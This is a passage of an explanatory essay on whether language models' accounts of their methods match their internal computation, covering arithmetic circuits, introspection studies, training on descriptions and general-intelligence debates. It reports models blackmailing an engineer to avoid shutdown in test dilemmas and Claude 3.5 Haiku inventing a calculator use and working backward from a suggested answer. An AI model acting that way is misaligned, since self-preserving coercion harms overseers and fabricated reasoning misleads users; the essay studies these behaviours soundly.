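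With circles like these, a model may not need a separate carry. In 27 + 64, the period-10 circle gives a last digit of 1 and the period-100 circle gives a total of about 91, so the tens digit is right without the model representing a carried one. That could be why removing the supposed carry from this same model did so little harm. It would also fit another result from Baeumel and colleagues. When they put the units from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, Llama 3 8B tended towards 572, although carrying the one from 7 + 5 would have made 582. Neither experiment tested this explanation, so it is only a guess.

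The experiment that changed the circles directly is weaker evidence than it looks. To show that the circles matter, the researchers trained probes for them on ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", they moved the positions on the circles from 7 to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. This worked for all the tasks, but only after they made the circles ten times their natural size. They say that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". A change this large can have effects that ordinary activations would not. The swaps between sums and calendar questions don't have this problem, because the swapped values came from real runs of the model. The swaps therefore support the claim that the model computes a sum more strongly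 than the magnified circles support the claim that it does so by rotation.

### How far the findings reach

A careful claim would be that when Llama 3.1 8B adds two whole numbers up to 100 in a single pass, a few neurons in layer 18 do much of the computation, mostly by tracking the remainders when the sum is divided by several periods. It would add that the model also uses these neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. This comes close to what Martin Davies meant by tacit knowledge of a rule, because one structure causes the behaviour across questions that look different.

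This method is not column addition. The small transformers that do carry also differ from the method taught in schools, because they sort the columns into three cases before they write anything. It is therefore wrong to say that these networks "just memorise" or that they have learned the textbook method.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses the shared addition mechanism as an example of a general circuit that could justify broader trust in a model. This is reasonable, since success with months is some evidence of success with weekdays if the same neurons handle both. But the paper also states that this mechanism can handle any kind of addition, which nobody has shown. Feucht and colleagues tested only sums of numbers up to 100 and questions that count forwards. Computing the right sum also doesn't guarantee the right answer. Llama answered every question about months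 correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% when the count went past December. It also couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, even though converting 14 to February is the same operation.

The mechanism may differ in other models. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B, which reads one digit at a time, must need some further method to put the digits together. They also expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and could add by using circles, by carrying, or in some way no one has looked for.

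## Whether a model's account of its method matches what it does

Asking a model how it worked out a sum is much easier than tracing the sum through its activations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did both with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first traced how Haiku completes 36 + 59 by looking at features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. Haiku uses two paths at once. One makes a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, where a feature that works like an entry in an addition table turns a 6 and a 9 into "ends in 5". Haiku answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

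The same table entry is active when Haiku predicts the year in a journal reference by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the entry affects the last digit.

The researchers then had Haiku answer 36 + 59 in one word and asked how it had got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. When they traced how it produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Part of the reply is right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the paths they traced contain no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits. As they acknowledge, their method doesn't capture everything a model does, so this is good evidence about one sum but doesn't prove that Haiku never carries.

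### Why the model gives the textbook explanation

Haiku produced 95 in one forward pass and its explanation in later ones. Those later passes can use attention to read activations from the first, so information about how the model got 95 may still be available. But training on text does little to teach a model to use that information, because people who explain 36 + 59 nearly always describe columns and carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch in much the same way. They say the model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add as training gradually adjusted its weights.

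If Haiku did carry, it would presumably give the same reply, so the reply tells us almost nothing about which method the model used.

The question "How did you get that?" was also a little ambiguous. It can be a request for a report, but a teacher who asks it often wants a justification. An adult who remembers that 7 + 5 is 12 might answer the question by counting up from 7. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) similarly compares a model's direct answers to easy problems with mental arithmetic, where a result can come to mind without conscious steps.

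### Steps written before the answer

Haiku described carrying only after it had answered, so the description can't have produced the answer. Haiku may still be able to carry. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1" before answering, the forward pass that adds the tens can use the 1.

Anyone who can edit the model's text can test this by changing the carried 1 to a 0 and letting the model continue. If the model uses the written carry, it should now answer 85. It would still have to work out sums like 3 + 5 + 1 internally, perhaps along two paths again. Its account would then be true of the columns but leave out how it adds single digits, as a pupil's account usually does. Models can rely on written steps to reach an answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in its five-digit multiplications.

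But a model can also invent the steps it reports. Lindsey and colleagues compared a real calculation with two invented ones. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and tracing showed that it had computed this. When the researchers suggested a wrong final answer, Haiku still got 8.

Haiku then had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. In one case, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the tracing found no sign of a calculation. In the other, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku worked backward from that answer, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (With the angle in radians, it is about 0.755.) When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Haiku moved away from 0.8. When they changed the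 suggested answer, its reasoning led to the new answer.

The 0.8 did lead to the final answer, since 5 times 0.8 is 4. Changing the 0.8 and watching the answer would therefore show that the model used it, but not that the model had worked backwards to get it. To test for that, the tester also has to change the hint.

### How people explain their own judgements

People make up explanations too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

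They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When Maier casually set one cord swinging, people typically thought of using a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had helped. When he also showed them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, they credited that instead.

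Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, without remembering the process. If so, an outsider should be able to explain a person's judgement about as well as the person can. They cite an experiment in which women read about a job applicant and judged her in four ways. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee, and asked the women how each fact had influenced them. Other women, who had seen only a short description of each fact, guessed what its influence would be.

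| Judgement | Correlation of women's reports with real influence | Correlation of women's reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real influence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

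That is a useful standard for language models as well. The evidence about people is less sweeping than is sometimes claimed. Critics have disputed the statistics in the job-applicant experiment and found signs of self-knowledge in the same data. Nisbett and Wilson say that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that their studies don't show people could never be accurate. They also mostly asked people what had influenced a judgement, whereas someone who has just carried a 1 on paper can probably report doing so.

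### Explanations that help predict answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next. A model might judge, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

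gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, they would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The two cases in each pair came from the same real dataset and usually differed in no more than two respects. Every model's explanations helped when averaged over five predictors, with gains between 11% and 36.5%.

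Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had any special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model that belonged to another family but had given the same answer. This test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
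| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations helped the predictors more than outsiders' explanations did, and the researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But the outsiders' explanations provided at least 88% of the benefit, so most of it came from having a plausible reason for the answer. Some of the remaining advantage may come from models rereading their own written reasoning. The Gemma models don't produce any, and their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 points, though still statistically significant.

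Some explanations misled the predictors. All five guessed wrong after reading the explanation about 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

An explanation can score well on this test without describing the model's method. Haiku's explanation about carrying and the explanation about two paths both predict that Haiku will answer 27 + 64 with 91, which it very likely will. The test is better suited to judgements, where we want to know which facts made a difference.

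It can also apply to mistakes in following a procedure. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, for example by answering 2 to 9. The program calls its inputs `max` and `min`. When the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 attempts. It had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

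Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's activations, and it predicted the effects of changed prompts no better than it did from the transcript alone.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models explain themselves badly because they have only learned to imitate people, it might help to train them on correct explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got such explanations from experiments on the models and used them as training answers. The models had to learn three things:

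- What a pattern of activity responds to. The researchers inserted the pattern into the prompt in place of a word, and the model had to describe it, for example as "city names".
- What happens after a swap of activations. The model had to say whether its completion of "Paris is the capital of" would change if it received activations from "Rome is the capital of", and to what.
- What happens without a hint. The model had to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a line such as "Hint: B", and to what.

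| Task | Model trained to explain itself | Different model trained to explain it | Same model without the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a pattern (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting a swap (Qwen3-8B) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predicting the removal of a hint (Qwen3-8B) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The first row is a quality score out of 100, and the others are percentages of fully correct answers. On the first task, copying the description of the most similar pattern in the training data scored 58.5, so the trained model had learned more than copying. Training was necessary, because without it Qwen said that removing a hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, when it actually did so about half the time.

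The advantage of explaining oneself is harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B, a slightly older relative, described Llama 3.1's patterns just as well as Llama 3.1 did, with a score of 77.0. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another better when their activations are more similar. The hint task doesn't involve reading activations, but Qwen may have done well on it by working out how it would answer without the hint. That would be an advantage over an outsider, but it's different from knowing how one arrives at an answer. The trained model also describes the copy that existed before the training, so it isn't strictly explaining itself.

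*Introspective Coupling* (2026) addresses part of this last problem. It reports that, as their behaviour changed, models trained on a fixed set of explanations described their current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to describe.

Other results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have special access to their own behaviour, though success on one task doesn't carry over easily to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models judged the randomness setting used to generate their own text no better than the setting used for other models' text. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a case in which models seemed to know their own grammatical judgements best, but similarity between models explained most of the effect.

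A model may also appear to introspect successfully without using any self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well or better. When the researchers based the labels on random categories, so that the words no longer revealed them, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Similarly, Haiku could have written its explanation from "36 + 59" and "95" alone.

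### What would show that an explanation uses the cause of the answer

Even if Haiku had described its two paths correctly, it might have been repeating text about language models from its training data. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks what evidence would show that an explanation draws on whatever produced the answer, and tests this with a cause the experimenter controls.

Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. In three small models, this raised the share of answers that matched the expert's by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain why they had chosen that answer, the models named the expert as a reason in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

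These transcripts show that the explanations are incomplete, but not whether the models used the expert's opinion when writing them. The models may have ignored the opinion at that stage, or it may have influenced the explanations without being mentioned. A mention would not settle the matter either, because the opinion is still in the prompt and the model could read it again.

Looking at activations can mislead too, since almost any large enough change to them affects what a model writes. Eftekharizadeh therefore requires a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but contains no information about which option the expert chose. Only the excess counts:

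specificity = effect of real intervention − effect of control

The right control depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Other possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect on the explanation | They matter for writing any text | Other components of the same kind, in the same layers and equally important in general |
| Copying activations from the answering pass changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option |
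| Editing the direction that encodes the expert's choice changes the explanation | Any similar edit would change it | A direction found in the same way after scrambling the labels |

For the last kind of evidence, the real edit must have a measurable effect, and the control must clearly produce less than half of that effect. Eftekharizadeh set these limits before looking at the test data, so that nobody could keep trying new measurements until one worked.

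Control experiments weakened the evidence that the explanation depends on activations from the answering pass. Copying those activations shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the scale used, but copying activations from a run with a different expert opinion shifted it by 0.189. In Llama 3.2 3B, the expert's choice was easy to read from the activations, and erasing the direction that encoded it had a larger effect than erasing a random direction. But erasing a direction based on scrambled labels had 61% to 76% of that effect.

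None of the three models met the standard. A fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, met it on one measure, but there the real edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments haven't established a link between the explanation and the cause of the answer. That caution is right, because the edits affected one position in the text at a time, the largest effect was about 0.3% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion, and the models sometimes had to explain an option they hadn't chosen.

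A similar test for addition could use the rough sum, which appears nowhere in the text. The experimenter would keep Haiku's answer at 95, replace the activity for "near 92" with the activity for "near 72", and ask Haiku what rough estimate it had used. If Haiku can report its own method, its reply should move towards 72, and should move clearly more than it does after an equally large edit that carries no information about the sum.

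## Whether training on a description produces the skill

Claude 3.5 Haiku describes column addition correctly but adds using a different method, so it seems to have learned the description and the skill separately. People can turn descriptions into skills, usually with some practice, and a language model can often follow instructions in its prompt. It is less clear whether a model can follow instructions it saw only during training.

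### Chatbots known only by description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this by training GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and the Aardvark chatbot gives a country's international calling code. The training text contained no replies from the chatbots. The researchers then gave GPT-3 a chatbot's name and a question, and it had to answer as that chatbot would, without writing any reasoning first.

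After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 replied correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the marking. When they used 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", instead of copies, the score rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots doing other tasks didn't help without the paraphrases.

They don't know why paraphrases help. Repeating one sentence may mostly teach a model to continue that sentence. That would fit their observation that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" doesn't become more likely to name Smith when prompted for the mayor.

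The models were better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them. With enough data, even the smallest model could describe what each chatbot did, but the models improved much less at behaving that way themselves.

A description can also help a model learn from later practice. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin. They gave it up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. Models that had trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote 88% of their reviews in German. Models that hadn't seen those descriptions never discovered the larger reward.

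But GPT-3 could already write German, so it only had to learn from the description when to do so. With an unfamiliar procedure, a model would also have to learn from the description how to carry it out.

### The documents behind a calculation

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that had contributed to a model's answers. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents. For each document, they estimated how much it had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. An exact figure would require training the model again without that document, so they used an approximation called an influence function.

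A model that recalls its answers should rely on different documents for different questions. The models mostly did so for factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain. But when they calculated the slope of a line through two points, a document that helped with one pair of points tended to help with other pairs too. This overlap was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but required no calculation.

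The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, they found two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a document outside the top 500 contained the result of at least one step.

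The slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or a program that computes it, appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

These results suggest that descriptions of a method contribute to the skill. But many of the influential documents were worked calculations with other numbers, so the models may have learned more from examples than from formulas. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed rare documents containing the answers, though they think models are unlikely to depend on such documents for simple subtraction and multiplication.

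### Functions known only from their code

To separate the effect of a description from the effect of examples, an experimenter has to control which procedures come with examples. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, did this with short computer programs. ("Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust a network's weights during training.) They generated 1,000 functions by randomly combining loops, conditions and arithmetic operations, and gave them made-up names. This is one of them:

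```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

It doubles a number and drops any minus sign, so Blaankle of −7 is 14.

The researchers used two kinds of training, each with its own penalty, or loss:

- declarative loss: −log p(s | c)
- execution loss: −log p(y | c, x)

Here, s is the function's code, c is text that identifies the function (such as its name), x is an input, and y is the correct output. The declarative loss is low if the model can write the code for Blaankle when it sees the name. The execution loss is low if the model can answer 14 when it sees the name and the input −7. Since the declarative loss involves no inputs or outputs, a model could reduce it to almost zero and still be unable to run the function.

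The main experiments used 200 of these functions. For 100 of them, the training data included both the code and 30 worked examples each. For the other 100, it included only the code, and the researchers tested the models on these. They tried two orders of training:

| Order | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and examples for the first 100 functions | Code for the other 100 |
| Retroactive | Code for all 200 functions | Examples for the first 100 |

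A model can't get a right answer in this test by recalling it, because the functions were newly generated and the training data gave no outputs for the ones tested.

Before training, every model scored zero. Training on only one stage of the proactive order raised the score very little. After both stages, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37% of the time for functions it knew only from their code.

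Each stage failed alone for a different reason. After only stage 1, the model had practised connecting code with results but had never seen the code for the test functions. After only stage 2, it had seen that code but had not practised connecting code with results.

Cook and colleagues explain the effect of the first stage in terms of gradients. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If η is the size of the step, then one step of training on a function's code changes the execution loss by approximately

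−η ∇L_exec · ∇L_decl

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative, and learning the code also makes the model better at running it. If they are at right angles, learning the code has almost no effect on running it. The researchers hypothesize that stage 1 aligns the gradients, but they don't report measuring them.

In the retroactive order, the model learned the code for the test functions in the first stage but couldn't run them. The second stage gave it practice with other functions and no new information about the test functions, yet it then began to run those too. This shows that a network can learn to act on descriptions, but it doesn't gain that ability automatically by learning a description. A model that lacks the ability now may acquire it later.

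Reinforcement learning worked better than imitation in this second stage. Models trained to imitate worked examples mostly memorised them at first, and took longer to improve on the other functions.

### What one instruction is worth

Cook and colleagues also compared training a model on a function's code with training it on examples of the function in use. One piece of code, which the model saw five times, worked about as well as up to 100 examples.

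That comparison leaves out the training needed to learn to use code. Both groups of models had been through stage 1, which included 3,000 worked examples (30 for each of 100 functions). Someone who wanted to teach a model one new function would do better to use 100 examples. Stage 1 is worthwhile only if there are many functions to teach.

Ordinary training isn't neatly split into two stages. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when trained on all the material in one mixture, but it came close to the two-stage result when the code was repeated often enough in different wording. The researchers suggest that the model learns little from code it sees early, because it hasn't yet learned how code relates to results. Since the web contains many differently worded explanations of common algorithms, models may learn some procedures from descriptions in this way without anyone planning it.

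The models also got some answers right without writing any steps, though fewer than with steps. To do this, a model had to get from the function's name to the output without the code in the prompt or in its own text. The researchers then tested combinations of two functions, such as applying Snurg to a number and Zibble to the result. GPT-4o sometimes succeeded at these without written steps, but the smaller models failed.

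Models learned less from English descriptions of the same functions than from code, though the difference was smaller for larger models. As with the invented chatbots, varying the wording around each description was essential.

Even after both stages, the models were less reliable than when they had the code in the prompt. Cook and colleagues describe their method as "compiling" instructions into the weights, by analogy with software that translates a program into a form a processor can run directly. But the results don't show that the models work this way. They might instead retrieve the code from memory each time and follow it, which in Martin Davies's terms would be closer to explicit representation than to tacit knowledge. The researchers did not look inside the networks to check.

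They did show that the effect isn't limited to computer code. They generated 200 artificial grammars with different rules, such as whether the verb comes before or after the object. For half of the grammars, the models saw only the rules. After either stage alone, the models followed these rules about as well as a random string of words would. After both stages, the models followed them far better and wrote the sentences without any intermediate steps.

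### Ciphers without the usual bias

A description can cover cases that are rare among the examples. The web has many more examples of a shift cipher with a shift of 13 than with most other shifts, but the code for the cipher works for any shift.

Cook and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could benefit from training on a description. They invented three variations on well-known ciphers and trained one version of the model on examples in which some shifts, such as 13, were much more common than others. They trained another version first on ordinary programming problems and then on only the code for the ciphers.

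The version trained on examples did worse on shifts other than the common ones. The version trained on code was more consistent, although both did better with very small and very large shifts, which move letters only a short way forward or backward in the alphabet. A third version, trained on both the code and the lopsided examples, did best. The code apparently corrected the bias in the examples, and the examples gave the model practice with these particular ciphers.

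GPT-4o already knew the standard ciphers, so it was probably adapting a familiar method rather than learning one from scratch. The result is still useful for testing a model for recall, because a model that does equally well on common and rare shifts may have learned the general rule from a description, even with few examples of the rare ones.

### Training on every step

The most direct way to teach a model to run programs is to train it on execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables after each line runs. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) ran about 300,000 Python functions on more than 1.5 million inputs in total and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting traces.

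The test was CruxEval, a set of short Python functions whose output a model has to predict. The prompt included the code, unlike in the tests with Blaankle.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Without further training | 37.8% |
| Trained to give the output directly | 49.3% |
| Trained to write all variables after each line | 78.7% |
| Trained to write only the variables that change | 79.7% |

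The last two rows differ from the second in two ways. The models trained on traces had learned from more detailed examples, and they could also write intermediate steps during the test. Without this training, however, Llama was poor at the individual steps. It correctly predicted the complete state of a program after the next line only 10.6% of the time, compared with 96.3% after training. Its original training probably included few such traces.

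To avoid writing out a long history, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also trained a version that takes only the program's current state and outputs the next one. This version correctly predicted 14,055 consecutive steps of a four-bit binary counter. Many of those steps must have been very similar, because the counter has only 16 values. The model also got a shorter run of the same program wrong. Still, a model that had learned only what a counter is supposed to do could hardly have predicted so many steps correctly.

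Learning to run code didn't clearly help the model write it. Adding traces to its general programming training raised its score on one standard code-writing test from 56.7% to 58.5% with the best mixture, but some other mixtures lowered the score. Training the model to predict a function's output also made it slightly worse at working backwards from an output to a possible input.

Trace training improves a model's ability to run a program in its prompt, while Programming by Backprop gets it to run a program it has to recall from training. A developer could use both, since a model that can't follow code in its prompt is unlikely to follow code it has only memorised. Training on procedures may help even before a model has been trained on much ordinary text, since *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short first phase on abstract, structured data improved what models later learned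 from language, code and mathematics.

### From procedures to conduct

Developers also use descriptions to influence how models behave. Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. A model trained on this document might be able to quote it without acting on it, just as Ryle's chess player could recite maxims without applying them.

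In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on fictional dilemmas in which a model can achieve its goal by acting unethically, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. After some general training in conversation, the model chose blackmail in 19% of cases, compared with 65% for a model that had not seen these texts.

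This is weaker evidence about descriptions than the experiment with random functions. The stories show good behaviour as well as describing it, so they are partly examples. The model also didn't need to learn how to refrain from blackmail, so the texts only had to change which existing abilities it used, as with Pangolin's German.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether their models had merely memorised the constitution. They found that models that recalled its contents better also gave better answers to open questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. They take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the document to some extent. But the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, so more training may have improved recall and conduct separately.

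The models, however, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned facts about a character named Claude without fully applying them to itself.

Training on examples of the right behaviour also had problems. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to the test. This reduced its rate of bad choices only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. But this training didn't improve the model's results in broader audits of its behaviour.

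They then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens, this worked as well on the original test as the other method had with 85 million, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Training the model to explain what someone else should do had changed what it did itself. The result depended on the quality of the explanations. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit the constitution, the model made bad choices 19% of the time.

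A low score on these tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. He also writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on dilemmas similar to the test fits this pattern, though training on advice is a partial exception. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, so it is hard to predict when a description of good conduct will change what a model does in an unfamiliar situation.

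## What the gap implies for claims about general intelligence

Both sides in the dispute over general intelligence can cite as evidence a model that explains planning well but plans badly. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones, but some of the dispute comes from people defining it differently.

### Explaining an ability and having it

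The simplest argument that language models are generally intelligent has two premises:

1. They correctly explain how to plan, learn and solve problems.
2. A system that correctly explains an ability has that ability.

It follows that the models can plan, learn and solve problems.

Few people defend the argument in this bare form, but people do rely on it when they ask a chatbot how it would run a project, like the answer, and put it in charge of one. The first premise is true of every leading model, but the second is false. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly, and two of the models that ran Deb and Krishnan's electronics importer did worse than a rule that used none of the symptoms. Business books explain planning at length, so a model that couldn't plan would probably still explain it well.

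The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a much stronger case in *Nature* in 2026, in an essay called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They say that it does, and they argue from what models do:

1. People are generally intelligent, although everyone makes mistakes and nobody is good at everything.
2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do in many fields, without examining their brains.
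3. Leading models perform at a human level across a similarly wide range of fields.

They conclude that, by the same standard, these models are generally intelligent too. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection or working the way humans do, so it wouldn't matter that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by an unusual method.

The second premise is harder to apply to machines than to people. We can infer something about a person's untested abilities from their exam results, because people's abilities tend to correlate. But a model may fail at things that anyone with the same results could do. Chen and colleagues can answer that no system could pass so many different tests by recall alone. That is probably true, but passing a test based on published material is still weaker evidence than solving a new problem, so their case depends heavily on how models handle new problems.

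Whether a model counts as generally intelligent also depends on whether the definition includes learning that lasts. A model with fixed weights can learn a new game from its prompt, but what it learned won't carry over to the next conversation unless someone saves its notes.

### Failing at a known procedure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), drew the opposite conclusion from Apple's experiment with the Tower of Hanoi. His argument is roughly this:

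1. Leading models can't reliably solve the puzzle with eight discs, even with the algorithm in the prompt.
2. A system that was close to general intelligence could.

He concludes that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, are "truly remote". He points out that Herbert Simon solved this puzzle with AI in 1957.

The first premise was true of the models and prompts that Apple tested. But GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, made more than a million correct moves in a row when software prompted it for one move at a time and chose each move by vote. The failure can therefore disappear in another setting, so Apple's result is better evidence of unreliable execution than of a missing ability.

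Marcus himself raises the main objection to the second premise, which is that many people also fail with eight discs. He replies that people fail mostly because their memory is limited, and that a model with gigabytes of memory doesn't have this limitation. But most of that memory holds the model's weights, which don't change while it works on a puzzle. The model has to keep track of the discs in its activations and the text it has written so far, where errors can build up.

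He also replies that AGI shouldn't copy human weaknesses. He wants human adaptability combined with a computer's reliability, and he wouldn't trust a system that forgets to carry the one. That requirement is sensible for software that runs a power grid, but as a definition of general intelligence it would exclude every human, so a model that falls short of it may not lack anything that people have.

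Marcus's definition also makes it hard to exclude tools. Lawsen found that models can write a short program that solves the puzzle. A model that has a computer run such a program combines adaptability with reliability in much the way Marcus describes. Marcus accepts that models can write this kind of code but says they don't do even this reliably.

He has argued more generally since 1998 that neural networks can handle problems like those in their training data but tend to fail on others. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he quotes with approval a software engineer who calls language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". The Tower of Hanoi is an odd example of this weakness because its solution is widely available online, though a list of 255 moves may still be unfamiliar. Unsolved problems would test his claim better.

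Zhang draws a different conclusion from similar failures. Zhang accepts that language models achieve general intelligence through sophisticated pattern matching, but argues that they lack "generalizable" intelligence, which requires a system to discover rules and reason from principles. In Zhang's view, models explain rules they can't reliably apply, and this comes from their architecture and the way they learn, so larger models of the same kind won't do better.

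Many models can explain an algorithm but make mistakes when they run it, and the same is true of people. Plenty of adults can explain long multiplication and still get a ten-digit product wrong. This gap alone can't rule out generalizable intelligence, because it would rule it out for most people too.

One study Zhang cites also counts against blaming the architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model on biographies and on questions about some of the people in them. When they asked about the others, the model was right less than 10% of the time, unless they had rewritten, reordered or translated the biographies in the training data. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the training text.

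Zhang tested only a few models and expects reasoning models to face similar limits, but leaves this for others to test. The newer models that Opper tried correctly answered the question about 9.9 and 9.11. That is only one famous question, but conclusions about language models in general need evidence from more than a few models from one period.

### Stored patterns

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, doesn't rest his case on any particular failure. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues from what he thinks a trained network is:

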